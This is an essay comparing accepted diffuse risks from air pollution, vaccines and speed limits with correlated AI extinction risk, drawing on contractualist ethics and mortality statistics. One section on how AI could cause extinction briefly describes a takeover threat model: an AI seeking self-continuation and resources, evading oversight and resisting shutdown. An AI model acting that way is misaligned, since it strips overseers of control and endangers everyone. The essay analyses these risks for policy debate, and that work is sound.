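# Air pollution, vaccination and traffic compared with the risk of human extinction from AI

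## Small risks to many people and one risk to everyone

Modern societies permit many activities that will almost certainly kill somebody. Factories and power stations release pollutants that shorten lives, mass vaccination occasionally causes a fatal reaction, and speed limits let people drive fast enough to kill one another. These are diffuse risks, meaning that each person faces a small chance of harm, but so many people face it that some will almost certainly be harmed, though nobody can tell beforehand who. Governments regulate all three activities, sometimes heavily.

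Many researchers think there is some chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill every human being. The probability of this is the AI extinction risk. Some people argue that a society that tolerates exhaust fumes and fast roads has already accepted trading small chances of death for large benefits, and that the same rule covers a small enough chance of extinction. Others think the familiar cases show why extinction is different. They disagree partly about the numbers and partly about which numbers matter morally, and a pair of invented cases helps to separate the two questions.

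### Two cases with the same expected deaths

Suppose an industrial chemical gives each of the world's 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Now suppose instead that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once, and otherwise harms nobody.

Individual risk is the probability that a given source kills a given person over a stated period. For both the chemical and the AI system, it is one in a million over the whole time that each is in use. Expected deaths equal the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's probability of dying, which in both cases is 8 billion times one millionth, or 8,000. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) does this calculation for the release of a single AI model.

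The possible outcomes are very different. The chemical would kill about 8,000 people, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. With the AI system, there is a 99.9999% chance that nobody dies and a one-in-a-million chance that everybody does. The AI system would never kill 8,000 people, because that figure is an average over these two outcomes. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Curran (2025) makes the same point with a similar pair of cases about a country of 100 million.

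The AI system in this example poses a correlated risk, meaning that people die together or not at all. Correlation is not always bad. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will certainly die. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. Either way, each person's risk is one in four and the expected toll is one death. Schelling thought the family should fly together, since this nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

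The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately. If each flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing, flying apart nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one of them, but it cuts the chance of losing both from one in a thousand to one in a million. The country can replace one leader much more easily than two. Whether correlated deaths are better therefore depends on what is lost when everyone in the group dies, beyond the individual deaths.

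### The chance of at least one death

People often describe the deaths from a diffuse risk as statistically certain. A short formula makes this precise. If each person dies with probability *p*, each survives with probability 1 − *p*. When the fates of *N* people are independent, the probability that all of them survive is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one death is whatever remains:

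1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For the chemical, *p* is one in a million and *N* is 8 billion. The probability that everyone survives therefore has more than 3,400 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) applies the same formula to a case devised by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a vaccine has an independent 0.1% chance of failing to protect each of a million children from a deadly virus. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and at least one death is again practically certain.

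When *p* is small, the chance that someone dies depends almost entirely on the expected number of deaths, *p* times *N*, so a large population alone does not make a death nearly certain. With one expected death, the chance that anyone dies is only about 63%. With five it is about 99.3%, and with ten about 99.995%. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) treats a risk of roughly 1/*n* to each of *n* people as making it nearly certain that someone suffers the harm, but the chance is only about 63%. This error does not affect the paper's main example, in which ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, because the expected number of injuries is ten.

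The formula multiplies the survival probabilities together, which is valid only if each person's survival is independent of everyone else's. With the AI system, either everyone survives or no one does, so the chance of at least one death is just *p*, one in a million, whatever the size of the population. *N* should be the number of independent risks, which equals the number of people only when each person faces a separate one. There are also intermediate cases. If the world consisted of eight sealed regions of a billion people each, and each region independently had a one-in-a-million chance of perishing as a whole, expected deaths would still be 8,000, but the chance of any death would be only about eight in a million.

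Unlike the risks from the chemical, the risks people face from real activities are often linked. A crash can kill everyone in a car, and a week of smog raises the danger across a whole city. But there are so many crashes and smoggy weeks, in so many places, that some deaths are still certain. The danger from AI is near the opposite extreme from the chemical. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, groups it with asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which either happen and kill a great many people or do not happen and kill none.

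A shared catastrophe can still become likely if developers take the risk repeatedly. Häggström points out that a developer who accepted a 2% chance of extinction for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and that competitors would do the same. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed one half after 35 releases.

### Raising the probability to 1%

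The example so far assumes that the AI system and the chemical each pose a one-in-a-million risk to any one person. Few people who worry about extinction from AI think the probability is that low, and published estimates range from far below 1% to nearly 100%. If the probability is 1%, each person's risk of being killed by AI is also 1%, ten thousand times the risk from the chemical, and expected deaths rise from 8,000 to 80 million.

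The chemical and the AI system now differ in two ways, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one difference to the other. To separate the two effects, the table adds a fourth case, a much deadlier chemical that gives each person an independent 1% chance of death.

| Case | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, one in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | virtually 100% | about 8,000 people die |
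| AI system, one in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.0001% | nobody dies, or everybody does |
| Chemical, 1% | 1 in 100 | 80 million | virtually 100% | about 80 million people die |
| AI system, 1% | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1% | nobody dies, or everybody does |

Someone who objects to the 1% AI system because one in a hundred is a high chance of being killed should also object to the 1% chemical, but that objection doesn't apply to an AI system with a one-in-a-million risk. Someone who objects because everybody would die together has an objection that applies to both AI systems but to neither chemical. Many people presumably hold both objections, but arguments for one do not support the other.

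In Häggström's opening example, a taxi driver offers to jump the taxi across a bridge that has begun to lift. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. The deaths are correlated, but a passenger travelling alone would surely refuse too, so most of the example's force seems to come from the size of the risk and the trivial gain rather than from the correlation.

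### Complaints, and whether to add them up

Much of the philosophical work on imposed risk starts from individual complaints. A complaint is a person's objection to an act or policy based on what it does to them. If a new night bus route would keep you awake, you have a complaint against it, and the more sleep you would lose, the stronger your complaint. A neighbour who sleeps soundly but thinks the route wastes public money has no complaint in this sense.

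Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, makes right and wrong depend on such objections. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* summarizes it as the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. More exactly, an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. For example, it is wrong for a motorist to block a hospital's ambulance entrance to save a short walk, because a patient in the ambulance could reasonably reject any rule allowing it. The patient's reason for rejecting such a rule is much stronger than the motorist's reason for wanting it.

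Complaints become harder to assess when nobody knows who will suffer. On the ex ante view ("from before"), the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects before the outcome is known. Each of Endörfer's ten million people under the flight paths then has only a weak complaint against air travel, because their chance of injury is one in a million, and the flights are permissible. On the ex post view ("from after"), the strength of a complaint depends on what the person ends up suffering. Someone under the flight paths will almost certainly be injured, and that person has a strong complaint even though nobody can yet say who it is.

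Rüger reports that Scanlon at first held the ex post view and later moved away from it, crediting an early version of Frick's work. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the dilemma for contractualists: ex post complaints make most public policy hard to justify, while ex ante complaints risk turning contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Aggregation means adding up the harms and benefits of different people to decide what to do. Curran gives the example of a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but stopping it would make all its passengers late. If harms add up, then with enough passengers the total delay outweighs the man's death, and the bystander should let the train hit him. Most people find this absurd, and many philosophers conclude that at least some harms must not be added up this way.

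This scepticism comes in degrees. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, uses the name No Aggregation for the view that a single serious harm takes priority over any number of lesser ones. On a more moderate view, Partial Aggregation, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. It is disputed whether a one-in-a-million chance of death is more like a lost limb or a headache, and the answer matters a good deal for both the chemical and the AI system.

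### How AI could cause extinction

Häggström's case for taking the danger seriously rests on three claims: machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take control of the world are possible, developers may build them fairly soon, and such a machine may pursue goals very different from ours unless its makers succeed in giving it the right ones. Almost any goal would give it reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources, and humans could get in the way of both. It could start without robots by acting through the internet and persuading or hiring people to do physical work. OpenAI's first safety framework had the company test whether its models could hack, help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, persuade people and operate on their own, all abilities such a machine might use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,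 Risks, and Safeguards* lists three abilities that could lead to a loss of control: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown.

Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote a probability of "doom" sometimes mean extinction and sometimes mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues that killing everyone would be harder than many people suppose. The risk of an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also be correlated, but it would not count towards the risk of extinction from AI.

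### Four views of the comparison

People who compare AI with pollution, vaccination and traffic hold roughly four positions. Some think AI's larger risk to each person calls for more precaution, meaning restricting or delaying the technology before anyone has established how dangerous it is. Others think AI resembles the risks that people accept for their own benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. A third group thinks certain deaths are harder to justify than a chance of extinction, so they consider the chemical worse than the AI system when both pose the same risk to each person. A fourth group judges risks by expected deaths alone, so they consider the chemical and the one-in-a-million AI system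 equally bad, at 8,000 expected deaths each.

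## How large the three risks are and who bears them

Real diffuse risks fall far more heavily on some people than on others, and estimates of deaths from air pollution have a wide margin of error. The imaginary chemical, by contrast, gave everybody the same risk, and anyone could calculate its death toll beforehand.

### Air pollution

Fine particles, which researchers call PM2.5 because they measure less than 2.5 micrometres across, do most of the damage. They come from vehicles, power stations, factories, farming, wildfires, cooking stoves and windblown dust, and breathing them for years raises the risk of heart disease, stroke, lung disease and several other illnesses. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight of all deaths, with a 95% uncertainty range of 6.4 to 9.4 million. Particles in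 outdoor air account for 4.9 million, smoke from household fuels for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. (These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some deaths count under two headings.)

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives a lower figure of 6.6 million deaths in 2021 in *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). Dementia may explain part of the gap. The Institute counted it for the first time in its 2025 edition and attributes 626,000 dementia deaths to polluted air, with a range of 75,000 to 1.8 million.

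No doctor can tell from a body that polluted air caused a heart attack, so researchers have to infer these deaths from statistics. They follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, adjusting for smoking and other differences. This yields a concentration-response function, which gives the rise in the death rate from a disease for each extra microgram of particles in a cubic metre of air. They then estimate what people actually breathe, using monitors, satellites and computer models, and work out how many deaths would not have happened when they did if the air had been much cleaner. If people die of a disease at *R* times the rate they would in clean air, the fraction of those deaths due to pollution is

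(*R* − 1) / *R*

The Institute attributes 25% of the world's deaths from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, to air pollution. This corresponds to an *R* of about 1.33, so air pollution raises the average death rate from the disease by about a third.

About one in four deaths from ischaemic heart disease is due to pollution, but the method only counts these extra deaths. Nobody can say which ones they are, even afterwards. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the 1980s that death rates alone also can't show whether pollution takes many years of life from a few people or a few years from many.

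With 8.1 billion people in the world, 7.9 million deaths a year means an average individual risk of about one in 1,000 per year. WHO's lower count gives about one in 1,200. After adjusting for age, the Health Effects Institute puts the yearly death rate at 195 per 100,000 people in South Asia and 16.7 in high-income countries, so an average South Asian faces nearly twelve times the risk of someone the same age in a high-income country. Dividing deaths by population without adjusting for age gives roughly 140 per 100,000 in South Asia and 40 in high-income countries, a ratio of about three and a half. This gap is smaller because pollution mostly kills old people (nearly 5 million of the dead were over 70) and high-income countries have a larger share of old people.

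Much of this pollution has little to do with industry. Of the 4.9 million deaths from outdoor particles, the Institute attributes 1.34 million to fossil fuels and about another million to household cooking fires. If we also count the smoke people breathe indoors, household fuels seem to kill more than twice as many people as fossil fuels do. Lelieveld and colleagues (2023), in *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels*, estimated that fossil fuels cause far more deaths, 5.1 million a year. The average person's yearly risk of dying from fossil fuel pollution is about one in 6,000 by the Institute's estimate and one in 1,600 by Lelieveld's.

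A family that cooks over a wood fire breathes the smoke but also benefits from the fire, though it usually burns wood because it cannot afford anything cleaner. Someone downwind of a power station may use none of its electricity, and pollution also drifts across borders. About 90% of the deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries. Within countries, poorer people often breathe dirtier air and have less access to healthcare. Small children are also vulnerable, and the Institute attributes 171,000 deaths of children under five to outdoor particles.

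Air quality rules allow a good deal of fine-particle pollution. WHO's guideline is a yearly average of no more than 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, and less than 1% of people live where the air meets it. About 36% live with more than 35 micrograms, and 11% live in places with no national air quality standard at all. The European Union aims for less than 10 micrograms by 2030. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its limit from 12 to 9, which it expected to prevent up to 4,500 deaths in 2032. Under President Trump the agency later asked a federal appeals court to strike down the stricter limit. The court refused in June 2026, so the limit remains in force for now (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

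The evidence suggests that air below such limits can still be harmful, even though US law requires the limits to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, notes that expert reviews have repeatedly favoured a straight-line relationship between pollution and harm, with no safe threshold, although uncertainty grows below about 8 micrograms. Regulators who set the limit at 9 micrograms are therefore probably choosing to let some people die.

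Since 1989, the EPA has normally considered the risk from a single industrial plant's toxic emissions acceptable if they give the most heavily exposed neighbour a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about one in 10,000. It also tries to keep that risk below one in a million for as many people as possible.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

The fraud Volkswagen admitted in 2015 is an unusually clear example of a tiny risk to each of a great many people. The company had sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the US with software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the pollution controls worked. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that react in the atmosphere to form fine particles and ozone.

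In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015) estimated how many people the cars' excess emissions would kill. They calculated that the cars had driven about 40.5 billion kilometres between 2008 and 2015 and emitted 36.7 million kilograms more nitrogen oxides than the official tests implied. They mapped these emissions across the country, used a model of atmospheric chemistry to estimate the extra pollution people breathed, and estimated the resulting deaths using concentration-response functions from a large American Cancer Society study. They estimated 59 early deaths (95% confidence interval 10 to 150), 87% of them from fine particles and the rest from ozone.

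The US had about 320 million inhabitants at the time, so each American's risk over the whole period was about one in 5.4 million, with an interval from one in 32 million to one in 2.1 million. Barrett told MIT News that the victims die a decade or more early on average. If each of the 59 lost a decade, the loss comes to about one minute of life per American.

Nobody could observe an effect this small directly. Averaged over Americans older than 30, the extra pollution was equivalent to breathing about 0.004 more micrograms of particles per cubic metre for one year, when the ordinary background was about 8. The estimate therefore assumes that very small increases in pollution raise death rates in proportion. If that is right, at least one death is practically certain even at the low end of the interval, because when ten deaths are expected, the chance of none is negligible.

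The Volkswagen case is a poor example of a risk that society accepts, because the emissions were illegal and could have cost the company around $20 billion in fines. Legal exhaust kills far more people. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that emissions from all US road transport caused about 58,000 early deaths in 2005 alone, roughly a thousand times the toll from Volkswagen's cheating over eight years. Volkswagen's conduct was presumably unacceptable because of the deception, the lawbreaking and how easily the company could have avoided the harm, since the size of the toll can't explain it. Barrett and colleagues estimated that repairing every car by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 of the 140 further deaths they expected.

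### How the US counts the benefits of cleaner air

For decades EPA estimated how many deaths its major air pollution rules would prevent and converted them into dollars using the value of a statistical life, a sum that governments attach to small reductions in risk. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) explained the change in an economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, especially now that US air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It said it would keep reporting the quantity of emissions but would not value their effects until it had enough confidence in its models.

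The turbine rule itself is minor. EPA expected it to cut yearly nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons by 2032 while saving the industry money. But the agency's reasoning would apply to any rule that affects these pollutants, and the health benefits of reducing them have made up most of the measured benefits of US federal regulation.

Resources for the Future objects that EPA had always reported ranges as well as central estimates, and that several scientific panels had reviewed its methods. It also points out that EPA still reports the costs of regulation in dollars, though those are uncertain too. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to put a dollar value on health effects does not mean ignoring them, and EPA head Lee Zeldin said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

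EPA is right that these estimates are uncertain, as the Volkswagen study's interval of 10 to 150 deaths shows. But a range can express that uncertainty, and leaving the number out makes it much harder to judge whether a rule is worth its cost. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* models the combined effect of recent and proposed US rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards. It predicts 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, which is about 5,000 a year, or a yearly risk of roughly one in 70,000 for each American.

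### Vaccination

The person who takes the risk of a vaccine usually gets much of the benefit, and the risk is very small. The best-known danger is anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction. *Risk of anaphylaxis after vaccination in children and adults* (McNeil et al., 2016) found 33 cases in the records of more than 25 million US doses, or about 1.3 per million. Nearly everyone recovers with prompt treatment.

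Other harms are specific to particular vaccines. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the rotavirus vaccine causes a bowel blockage in between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 infants, which doctors can usually treat. The combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes a temporary bleeding disorder after about one in every 30,000 to 40,000 doses. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 can inflame the heart muscle, mostly in teenage boys and young men, at a rate of tens of cases per million second doses. Most patients recover.

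The yellow fever vaccine is among the most dangerous in regular use. For about three in every million doses, there is a reported case of the weakened vaccine virus attacking the internal organs, and about half of these patients die. The risk of death is about one in 700,000 per dose, though it is higher for people over 60. Doctors give the vaccine mainly to people who live in or travel to places with yellow fever, which kills a substantial share of those who become severely ill.

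Vaccination also has very large benefits. Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* that vaccination against 14 diseases had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974. Measles kills one to three of every 1,000 infected children in the US, according to the CDC, and two doses of vaccine prevent about 97% of cases.

How much a vaccine benefits one child depends on whether other families vaccinate. Suppose for illustration that a measles vaccine kills one child in 10 million and that measles kills one infected child in 1,000. Vaccination then lowers a child's risk of death if an unvaccinated child's chance of catching measles is above about one in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that during an outbreak, but it could be lower in a community where nearly everybody else is immune. In that case, a family thinking only of its own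 child might prefer to rely on its neighbours' immunity.

If enough families refuse vaccination, measles returns. One infected person passes it to perhaps 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so about 95% of people must be immune to stop it from spreading. WHO reports that childhood vaccination remains below target and that gaps in immunity are contributing to outbreaks. An unvaccinated person is more likely to catch measles and pass it on. Refusing a vaccine therefore also imposes a risk spread across many other people, including some who can't be vaccinated because they are too young or have weak immune systems.

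Polio vaccination is a harder case, because the oral vaccine can harm people who never took it. It contains live, weakened poliovirus that multiplies in the gut and can spread to other people. This helps immunise a community cheaply, but occasionally the virus regains its ability to damage nerves. In the US it paralysed about one person for every 2.4 million doses distributed. Some of those paralysed had caught the virus from a recently vaccinated child.

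The oral vaccine's risk was worth taking while wild polio was common, since the wild virus paralyses about one in 200 people it infects. But the last case of wild polio caught within the US occurred in 1979. Between 1980 and 1999 the oral vaccine paralysed 154 people there, according to CDC, or about one for every 500,000 births. It caused nearly all US polio cases in those years. In 1997 the US began giving children an injected vaccine, made from killed virus that cannot cause polio, before the oral one, and in 2000 it stopped using the oral vaccine.

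The injected polio vaccine costs more and does less to stop the virus from spreading through the gut, so many poorer countries still rely on the oral one. Where too few children receive it, the vaccine virus can circulate long enough to become dangerous, and such outbreaks have paralysed hundreds of people a year recently. The global eradication campaign estimates that vaccination has saved about 20 million people from paralysis, so the oral vaccine has done far more good than harm. The oral vaccine's history in the US suggests that people tolerate a diffuse risk partly because there is no safer way to get the same benefit, and that a risk can become unacceptable without growing. Governments in many countries compensate people injured by vaccines.

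### Speed limits and road deaths

Traffic killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), and remains the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. The death rate has fallen by 21% since 2011, but the number of deaths has fallen by only 9% because the population grew, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. In the US, deaths peaked at more than 43,000 in 2021 and fell to about 36,600 in 2025, according to official figures reported by AgriNews (2026).

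Speed limits are the closest case here to a deliberate choice between lives and convenience. In 1987 the US Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and most did. The limit on urban interstates stayed at 55. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) compared changes in speeds and death rates on the rural interstates with changes on roads where the limit had stayed the same. Average speeds rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and the death rate by about 35%. Across the 21 states with suitable data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death.

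That is about 14 years, counting all 24 hours of each day. A typical person who dies in a crash loses about 40 years of life, so the higher speed limit seems to have lost people considerably more time than it saved them. The states may have valued an hour saved on the road more than an hour of ordinary life, or they may not have known how many people would die.

A 35% rise in deaths is surprisingly large for a 4% rise in speed. Fatal crashes rise with roughly the fourth power of average speed, according to an old rule of thumb in road safety research, which would predict an increase of about 17%. If the true effect were half what Ashenfelter and Greenstone found, drivers would have saved about 250,000 hours per death, and the time saved would be much closer to the years lost.

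However, a later study, Van Benthem's *What Is the Optimal Speed Limit on Freeways?* (2015), found an effect at least as large. It compared roads in western states where limits rose in 1987 and 1996, again with roads where limits stayed the same. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. It also increased air pollution, and fetal deaths near the affected freeways rose by about 9%. Van Benthem concluded that the total costs were two to ten times the benefits, although many drivers gained on balance because they saved time and much of the cost fell on other people.

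Wales tried the opposite policy in September 2023, when it lowered the default limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph. Average speeds on a sample of main roads fell by about 4 mph in the first months, and Welsh police records for the first year and a half show roughly a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads than before. Some of this fall may reflect a longer downward trend, and there are too few deaths on these roads to measure the effect on deaths precisely. Almost half a million people, in a country of about 3 million, signed a petition against the change, and the Welsh Government later invited councils to return some roads to 30 mph. People sometimes accept a road risk they know about, and many in Wales were apparently willing to have more injuries in return for faster journeys.

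A driver who goes faster saves some time and takes on some of the added risk, while a pedestrian beside the road takes on risk without gaining anything. A US study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that a pedestrian's average risk of death is about 10% when hit by a vehicle at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. The driver of a modern car would usually be unhurt in a collision with a pedestrian at any of those speeds.

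According to WHO's 2023 road safety report, pedestrians made up 23% of the world's road deaths, cyclists and motorcyclists together 27%, and car occupants about 30%. AgriNews reports that US pedestrian deaths fell by 7% in 2025 but were still higher than before the pandemic. Most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, and nearly all buy goods that arrive by road, so they benefit from traffic too. But a child or an old person who seldom travels by car benefits much less than a commuter and is often more vulnerable.

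### Whether each person's risk is really tiny

One factory, one vaccine dose or one trip exposes each person to only a tiny risk. Discussions of these cases often assume the same of pollution, vaccines and traffic in general, but this is much less true of all the pollution or traffic a person encounters in a lifetime.

The risk of dying in traffic is small on any one trip but adds up over a lifetime. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 36,600 traffic deaths means about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A ten-mile trip therefore has about a one in 9 million chance of killing somebody. The country's driving equals about 965 such trips a year per inhabitant, so the average risk of death is one in 9,300 a year and about 0.8% over a 79-year life. British roads are much safer, with about 1,600 deaths a year and a lifetime risk of about 0.2%. The average lifetime risk worldwide is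 about 1%.

These lifetime figures are the yearly risk multiplied by life expectancy. Another method is to divide the deaths from one cause by all deaths. With 61 million deaths worldwide in 2023, this gives about 1.9% for traffic and 13% for air pollution. The methods disagree because the world's population is young. Few people are now at the ages when most deaths occur, so causes that kill the young make up a larger share of deaths than they will over the lifetimes of people alive today. Multiplication is better for traffic, which kills at all ages. For air pollution it gives only about 7%, which is too low because most people have yet to reach the ages at which pollution is most dangerous. The table therefore uses shares of deaths for pollution, except for the single factory and the Volkswagen cars.

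| Source of risk | One dose or trip | One year | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's excess emissions, 2008–2015, average American | – | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 5.4 million |
| One US factory at the usual upper limit, most exposed neighbour (cancer) | – | about 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yellow fever vaccine, one dose | 1 in 700,000 | – | 1 in 700,000 |
| Oral polio vaccine, US, 1980–1999 (paralysis) | 1 in 2.4 million | – | 1 in 500,000 |
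| Ten-mile drive, US (death of anyone) | 1 in 9 million | – | – |
| All traffic, Britain | – | 1 in 42,000 | 0.2% |
| All traffic, US | – | 1 in 9,300 | 0.8% |
| All traffic, world | – | 1 in 7,100 | about 1% |
| Fossil fuel pollution, world | – | 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 1,600 | 2% to 8% |
| All air pollution, high-income countries | – | 1 in 2,400 | about 4% |
| All air pollution, world | – | 1 in 1,000 | about 13% |

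The lifetime figures are based on today's death rates, so they will be too high if air keeps getting cleaner and roads safer. They also count every death equally, although road crashes often kill young people and pollution more often kills people over 70.

Whether AI looks more dangerous than pollution or traffic can depend on which sources and what period are compared. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone is 100 times the limit on lifetime risk for one factory's most exposed neighbour, but about equal to the average person's lifetime risk from traffic and well below the lifetime risk from air pollution. If the 1% applied to a single year, it would be about ten times the yearly risk from all air pollution. One factory is a reasonable counterpart to the release of one AI model, since in both cases somebody decides whether to permit that source. All industrial pollution or all traffic over several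 decades is a better counterpart to the whole development of AI over the same period.

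## The view that AI's larger risk to each person calls for more precaution

If advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, it exposes each person to a hundred times the lifetime risk that US rules usually let a factory impose on its most exposed neighbour. Some people think this explains why society may permit the factory but should hold back AI. They believe people may impose small risks on one another for ordinary benefits, but need much better reasons to impose larger ones.

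The most careful defence of this view comes from ex ante contractualism. Its supporters can explain why vaccination and driving are usually permissible, and the same explanation limits the risk that AI developers may impose. The argument doesn't require counting future generations, adding up deaths or believing that it is worse for people to die together.

### Frick's three vaccines

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. To compare the vaccines, Rüger sets the value of a healthy life at 10, life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0.

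| Vaccine | Effect | Expected value for one child | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with a paralysed leg | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 identified children die | 10 or 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose only vaccines 1 and 2 are available for Ann, one of the children. Her life will be worth 8 if she gets vaccine 1, and its expected value is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99, if she gets vaccine 2. Someone who cared only about Ann would give her vaccine 2. The exact numbers don't matter much. Vaccine 2 would still be better for her if a paralysed leg made her life only 1% worse, or if the leg were valued as in the table but vaccine 2 failed 19% of the time.

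Every other child is in Ann's position, so Frick treats the decision about a million children as a million identical decisions about one child. If vaccine 2 is best for each child taken alone, whoever chooses it can justify the choice to each of them by saying, in Rüger's words, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." This is true even of a child who dies, but it would be false if the children had been given vaccine 1. Philosophers call the general rule the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any other option does.

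The children's interests conflict over vaccine 3. If the alternative is vaccine 1, each of the 1,000 identified children loses a life worth 8 under vaccine 3, while each of the others gains 2 by keeping the use of a leg. Contractualists do not add up the 999,000 smaller gains, so they choose vaccine 1. If the alternative is vaccine 2, each identified child loses 9.99 under vaccine 3, while each of the others gains only 0.01. Vaccine 2 is clearly preferable, even though about 1,000 children die either way.

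Frick supposes that vaccine 2 fails independently for each child, but the reasoning about Ann does not depend on this. If the vaccine had a 0.1% chance of failing all million children together, her prospects would still be worth 9.99. Correlation therefore makes no difference on the ex ante view. A chemical and an AI system that both pose a one-in-a-million risk to each person are equally easy to justify if they bring the same benefits. On this view, AI calls for more precaution only if it is more dangerous to each person or benefits them less.

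In Frick's argument, a probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports an outcome. This suits AI, because nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction. Frick also considers a vaccine that will fail certain children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks a government may skip the test because it is only required to spend so much on finding out, though presumably it could not skip an inexpensive one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a release by citing a low estimate of the danger if modest further research might have shown the estimate to be wrong.

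Rüger finds the argument about Ann seductive but rejects it. One reason is that, under this argument, a doomed child has a weaker complaint merely because nobody knows which child it is.

### Small risks in public policy

James defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* and tries to keep it from turning into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He allows governments to add up costs and benefits across people, but only where nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risk they personally bear. A transport ministry could use these totals to decide which junctions to improve, but not to justify a road scheme that left one village in serious danger. A 1% risk of death for everyone would seem to give people a reasonable complaint unless each of them gained a good deal from it.

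James also points out that the same risk can matter to one decision-maker and not to another. The chance of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for a careful driver to consider, but a regulator who knows about thousands of such trips may have to consider it. An engineer making a minor improvement to an AI model may be in the driver's position, while a government overseeing the whole industry is in the regulator's.

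People may drive to work knowing that they might hit a pedestrian, even though they may not run one over to get there on time. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks contractualists are well placed to explain how people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. But it is hard to say what "directly" means. Philosophers have traditionally distinguished the deaths a person intends from those they merely foresee, but Lenman finds it hard to justify giving this distinction so much moral weight. If he is right, AI developers have to defend the size of the risk and their reasons for taking it, and cannot rely on their lack of intent to kill anyone.

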